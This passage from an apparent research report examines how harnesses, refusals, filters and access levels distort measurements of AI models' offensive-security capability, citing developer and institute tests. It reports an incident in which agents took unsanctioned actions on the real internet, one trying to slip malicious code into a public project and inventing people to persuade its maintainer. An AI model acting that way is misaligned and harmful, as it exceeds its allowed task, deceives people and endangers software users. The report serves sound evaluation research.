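A harness can also raise one model's score and lower another's. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with a harness called OpenCode than with two others, apparently because of a limit on the length of each response. Another model did best with OpenCode. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that a leading chat model did better with a light harness and a leading reasoning model did better with a strict one. If an alteration changes how long a derivative reasons before it acts, a strict harness could favour one model in the pair for that reason alone.

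*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of harness has a small effect. It ran three strong open-weight models on 642 coding tasks under three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. This suggests that large harness effects are avoidable. However, the harnesses were established ones and the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so the finding may not apply to a custom harness that one model can barely operate.

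Limits on time or messages can also favour one model. In Garg and colleagues' test, an agent that used up its 70 messages scored zero for the whole task, including the steps it had already completed. DeepSeek-v4-flash lost 12 of 50 tasks this way, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when the limit no longer stopped it. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled the usual one-hour limit because it was cutting off their slowest models most often. David and Gervais also limited each run's time and number of model calls. A derivative that writes shorter answers, or goes straight to the right file, could finish more tasks within those limits without being better at security.

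Testers can guard against these effects by requiring both models to solve most of a set of very easy coding tasks in the harness before the security test. If either model can't, the testers should repair the harness or the model's settings and try again, using tasks that won't appear in the final comparison. Once both models pass, the testers should run the pair under at least two harnesses and publish the gap for each. The stock Gemma models would not have met the coding requirement, since they had no successes in 200 coding runs between them.

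## Offensive capability in tests by developers and government institutes

Developers can test their leading models without safeguards, and they give some government institutes similar access, which outside researchers seldom get. Tests by both groups are the best evidence of what the strongest models can do in offensive security. They are much weaker evidence of the effect of safety training, because developers seldom publish scores for more than one version of a model.

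### How refusals hide capability

Developers test for dangerous capabilities partly to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that refuses a task during such a test scores zero on it, even if it could have done the task. The developer might then choose weaker safeguards than the model needs, and anyone who got past them could use the capability the test missed.

In an extreme example from outside security, Anthropic tested models on running a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media (system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026). The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. The fully trained version refused to take part, so a test of that version alone would have found no capability.

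Refusals sometimes hide only part of a model's skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 48.44% on 156 questions about errors in biology experiments, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. Astra refused about 24% of the questions if the adjustment leaves refused questions out, or about 15% if it counts them as correct. Both scores exceed the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold, so refusals did not affect the conclusion. On a harder test, the same share of refusals could lower a capable model's score below the threshold.

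Leaving out refused questions also creates the selection effect described earlier. OpenAI therefore reports scores from a helpful-only version in the areas of biology where it has trained its models to refuse.

### Which version the testers used

Some testers switch off the filters around a model, while others use a version with different training. The UK AI Security Institute disabled developers' filters to measure the most a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The phrase "without safeguards" can therefore describe a model that still has all its safety training.

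| Test | Configuration, in the tester's words | Learned refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, finding and exploiting flaws with Mythos 5.1 | "with safeguards off, via the API" | Present |
| Anthropic, malicious coding requests to Mythos 5.1 | "without additional safeguards that may be present at deployment time" | Present |
| Anthropic, influence campaigns | a helpful-only variant "with reduced harmlessness training" | Reduced |
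| OpenAI, exploit tests of Astra | "with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration" | Present |
| OpenAI, biology tests for its highest risk level | "a helpful-only version of the model" | Reduced or absent |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | "cyber classifiers were deliberately switched off" | Presumably present |

Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test, although the company describes it as a model that "has no safeguards". Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate security requests ten times each, and the model helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Its security scores therefore measure a safety-trained model without filters, which is S₁ in the earlier formula, not the missing S₀.

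Even testing a helpful-only version may not measure S₀. Anthropic's description of the influence test refers to "reduced" harmlessness training. If some of that training remained, a comparison with the production model would underestimate the effect of safety training.

### Willingness to help and working attacks

Some offensive benchmarks count how often a model agrees to help with attacks. CyberSecEval, which also supplied the harmless "borderline" prompts, includes requests for such help. Another model judges whether each answer would be useful to an attacker, but nobody tests whether the attack works. Anthropic's malicious coding requests also measure willingness, although Anthropic counts refusals as successes.

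Capture-the-flag challenges, simulated networks and exploit tests require a working result. For example, ExploitBench gives an agent 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. An automatic checker looks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running commands of the attacker's choice. According to Anthropic, the checker repeats the attack with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an agent can't pass by copying an address that happened to work once.

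Suppose a stock model refuses 80 of 100 requests for help with attacks and its derivative refuses 10. On a test of willingness, the score could rise from 20% to 90% even if both models have the same knowledge. Now suppose both can break into 15 of 100 practice servers, but the stock model refuses to attack five of those 15. The stock model scores 10%, and the derivative, which attacks all 15, scores 15%. Fewer refusals raise this score too, but only by adding attacks that the stock model already had the skill to carry out.

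OpenAI's results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show that willingness and skill can change in opposite directions. The first row comes from *Path to Astra* and the others from the system card. Irregular, an AI security company, ran the last two tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed security requests written to get past refusals | 59% | 91.5% |
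| Reverse-engineered a program, with four attempts (SRE-Bench) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Broke software similar to OpenAI's internal systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Found and exploited flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Completed a long attack at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A tester who measured only willingness would have rated Astra the less dangerous model, although it was much better at attacks. The gap in refusals may be exaggerated. OpenAI says in the system card that it built its fixed sets of adversarial prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low refusal rate may partly result from the choice of prompts. The comparison also doesn't rule out that safety training reduced Astra's capability, because the two models differ in many other ways.

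One test required Mythos 5.1 to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's normal defences removed. It succeeded in 245 of 250 runs (98%), so safety training can't have lowered its score by more than about 2 percentage points, whether through refusals or lost skill. This limit applies only to that test. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs (54%), so the loss there could be much larger.

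A model can produce a working attack without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that, so OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score is too high. OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this test, so memory can't explain all of its advantage.

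Scoring rules also differ between developers. OpenAI combines Astra's progress over five attempts at each flaw, and one complete attack earns full marks. Anthropic's comparable figure of 78% for Mythos 5 measures progress over three randomly chosen attempts. Reporting the number of attempts and the access level would prevent confusion, since either could account for part of the gap between 78% and 100%.

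### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic releases the same weights at two safeguard levels, which is the closest thing to a public experiment on a leading model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their filters, as did Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Fable's filters flag a request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has not published scores for both levels on its security capability tests. It gives no scores for either Fable model because the filters "consistently fire" on these tests and the results would be "nearly identical" to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's scores are therefore the nearest available substitute.

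| Test | Opus 4.8, as a stand-in for Fable | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average signs of progress out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| OSS-Fuzz, caused a memory-related crash in open-source software | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| CyberGym, reproduced a known flaw | 78.1% | 83.8% | – |
| Firefox, wrote a working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 ranges from about 6 percentage points for reproducing a known flaw to 80 points for writing a Firefox exploit. If Anthropic's estimate is right, an ordinary user loses most of Mythos 5's ability to build exploits because of the filters, but much less of its ability to reproduce flaws. This pattern depends largely on what Opus 4.8 can already do, and the same filters would produce larger gaps with a weaker fallback model.

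Opus 4.8 is also an imperfect stand-in. In the June system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some work before Opus 4.8 would have taken over. But Opus 4.8 has its own security filters, which Anthropic switched off for its ExploitBench test. A Fable 5 user might trigger those filters too and get a lower score.

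The substitution is even less certain for Fable 5.1, which lets users search source code for flaws. If a test involves only that task, the answers should usually come from the newer weights. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test also requires the model to develop an attack, which may be why the test still triggered the filters.

Anthropic has published results from testing Fable 5 itself for resistance to misuse. An automated attacker got it to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default filters. Anthropic designed the tasks so that even Opus 4.6 could usually complete them, so Fable 5's low score reflects blocking rather than a lack of skill. The large gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, its supposed stand-in, is another reason not to treat their scores as interchangeable.

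A comparison of the two safeguard levels measures:

**effect of filters = score with filters − score without filters**

Both scores come from the same weights, so the gap between them doesn't reflect any skill that safety training added or removed, or any refusal that the model would produce at both levels. A gap of 80 points would show that the filters work, but safety training could still have removed a great deal of the model's skill or none.

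Rerouting can also affect tests that aren't about security skill. In an outside test of whether hidden instructions could mislead an agent, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs switched to Opus 4.8. The test was meant to measure the product customers use, so including those runs was appropriate. A researcher studying Fable 5.1's weights would have had to exclude them.

### Access levels for GPT-6 Astra

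OpenAI also offers Astra at different levels of access. The standard release refuses advanced security work, including demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced work and planned to include defenders with Daybreak Blue access.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI charts Astra's exploit results with Daybreak Blue access but gives no corresponding score for the standard release. The published results therefore show what an approved defender could do with the model, but not how much less an ordinary user could do.

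Comparing access levels could be more informative for Astra than for Claude, because OpenAI trained the stricter refusal boundary for high-risk users into the model itself. If OpenAI turned off all filters and ran the same security tests under the ordinary and strict boundaries, the weights would be identical and only the learned refusals would differ. The results would show how many more tasks the model fails because of the extra refusals. They wouldn't reveal whether training had reduced the model's skill, because both tests would use the same trained weights.

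OpenAI could also compare GPT-5.5-Cyber, its more permissive model, with GPT-5.5 after turning off the filters on both. This would resemble a same-lineage comparison.

### Institute tests with filters off

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two of its simulated networks, with developers' security filters off and the open internet available. In its incident report, AISI focuses on what the agents did outside these networks and doesn't compare the models' success rates.

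In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer rejected it.

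These runs are weak evidence about how often models behave this way. Some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But other agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

The incident does show that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't guarantee that it will avoid harmful methods of its own choosing. With no filters in place, Mythos 5 refused 90.7% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test. Yet in AISI's test it attacked a real software project, unasked, while trying to complete its assigned task.

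AISI also contributed results to Anthropic's June system card. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts but failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. Anthropic states that it obtained its security results with safeguards off. This appears to cover AISI's tests, but AISI doesn't state in its summary whether safeguards were on or off. The institute also worked with "early checkpoints", which may not have had all the safety training of the released model.

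With filters off, AISI can measure what a model can do after safety training. To measure the effect of the training, it would also need a version without that training and would have to run both on the same networks.

### Helpful-only and production scores side by side

No developer appears to have published scores for helpful-only and production models side by side on security tasks. The nearest examples are Anthropic's influence campaign tests, where the production model refused everything, and the biology tests in OpenAI's system card for Astra.

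| Biology test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 0.40 | 0.35 | Higher |
| Predicting whether viruses can enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| Predicting how a virus and its host evolve | 13.13 | 12.58 | Lower |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.0% | 0.0% | Higher |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and both versions scored zero on the fourth. These results show no sign of a large loss from safety training. But the tests mostly involve analysing data, and Astra may not have refused any of them. The small differences could come from chance or from other differences in how OpenAI trained the two versions. Security tasks that require a working attack are more likely to provoke refusals, so the biology results are a poor guide to the results of a security comparison.

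Anthropic may already have such results. Under its compliance framework, it lets outside evaluators test versions of a model "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". Anthropic could publish both versions' scores on a test such as ExploitBench, along with the number of refusals, without releasing the helpful-only model.
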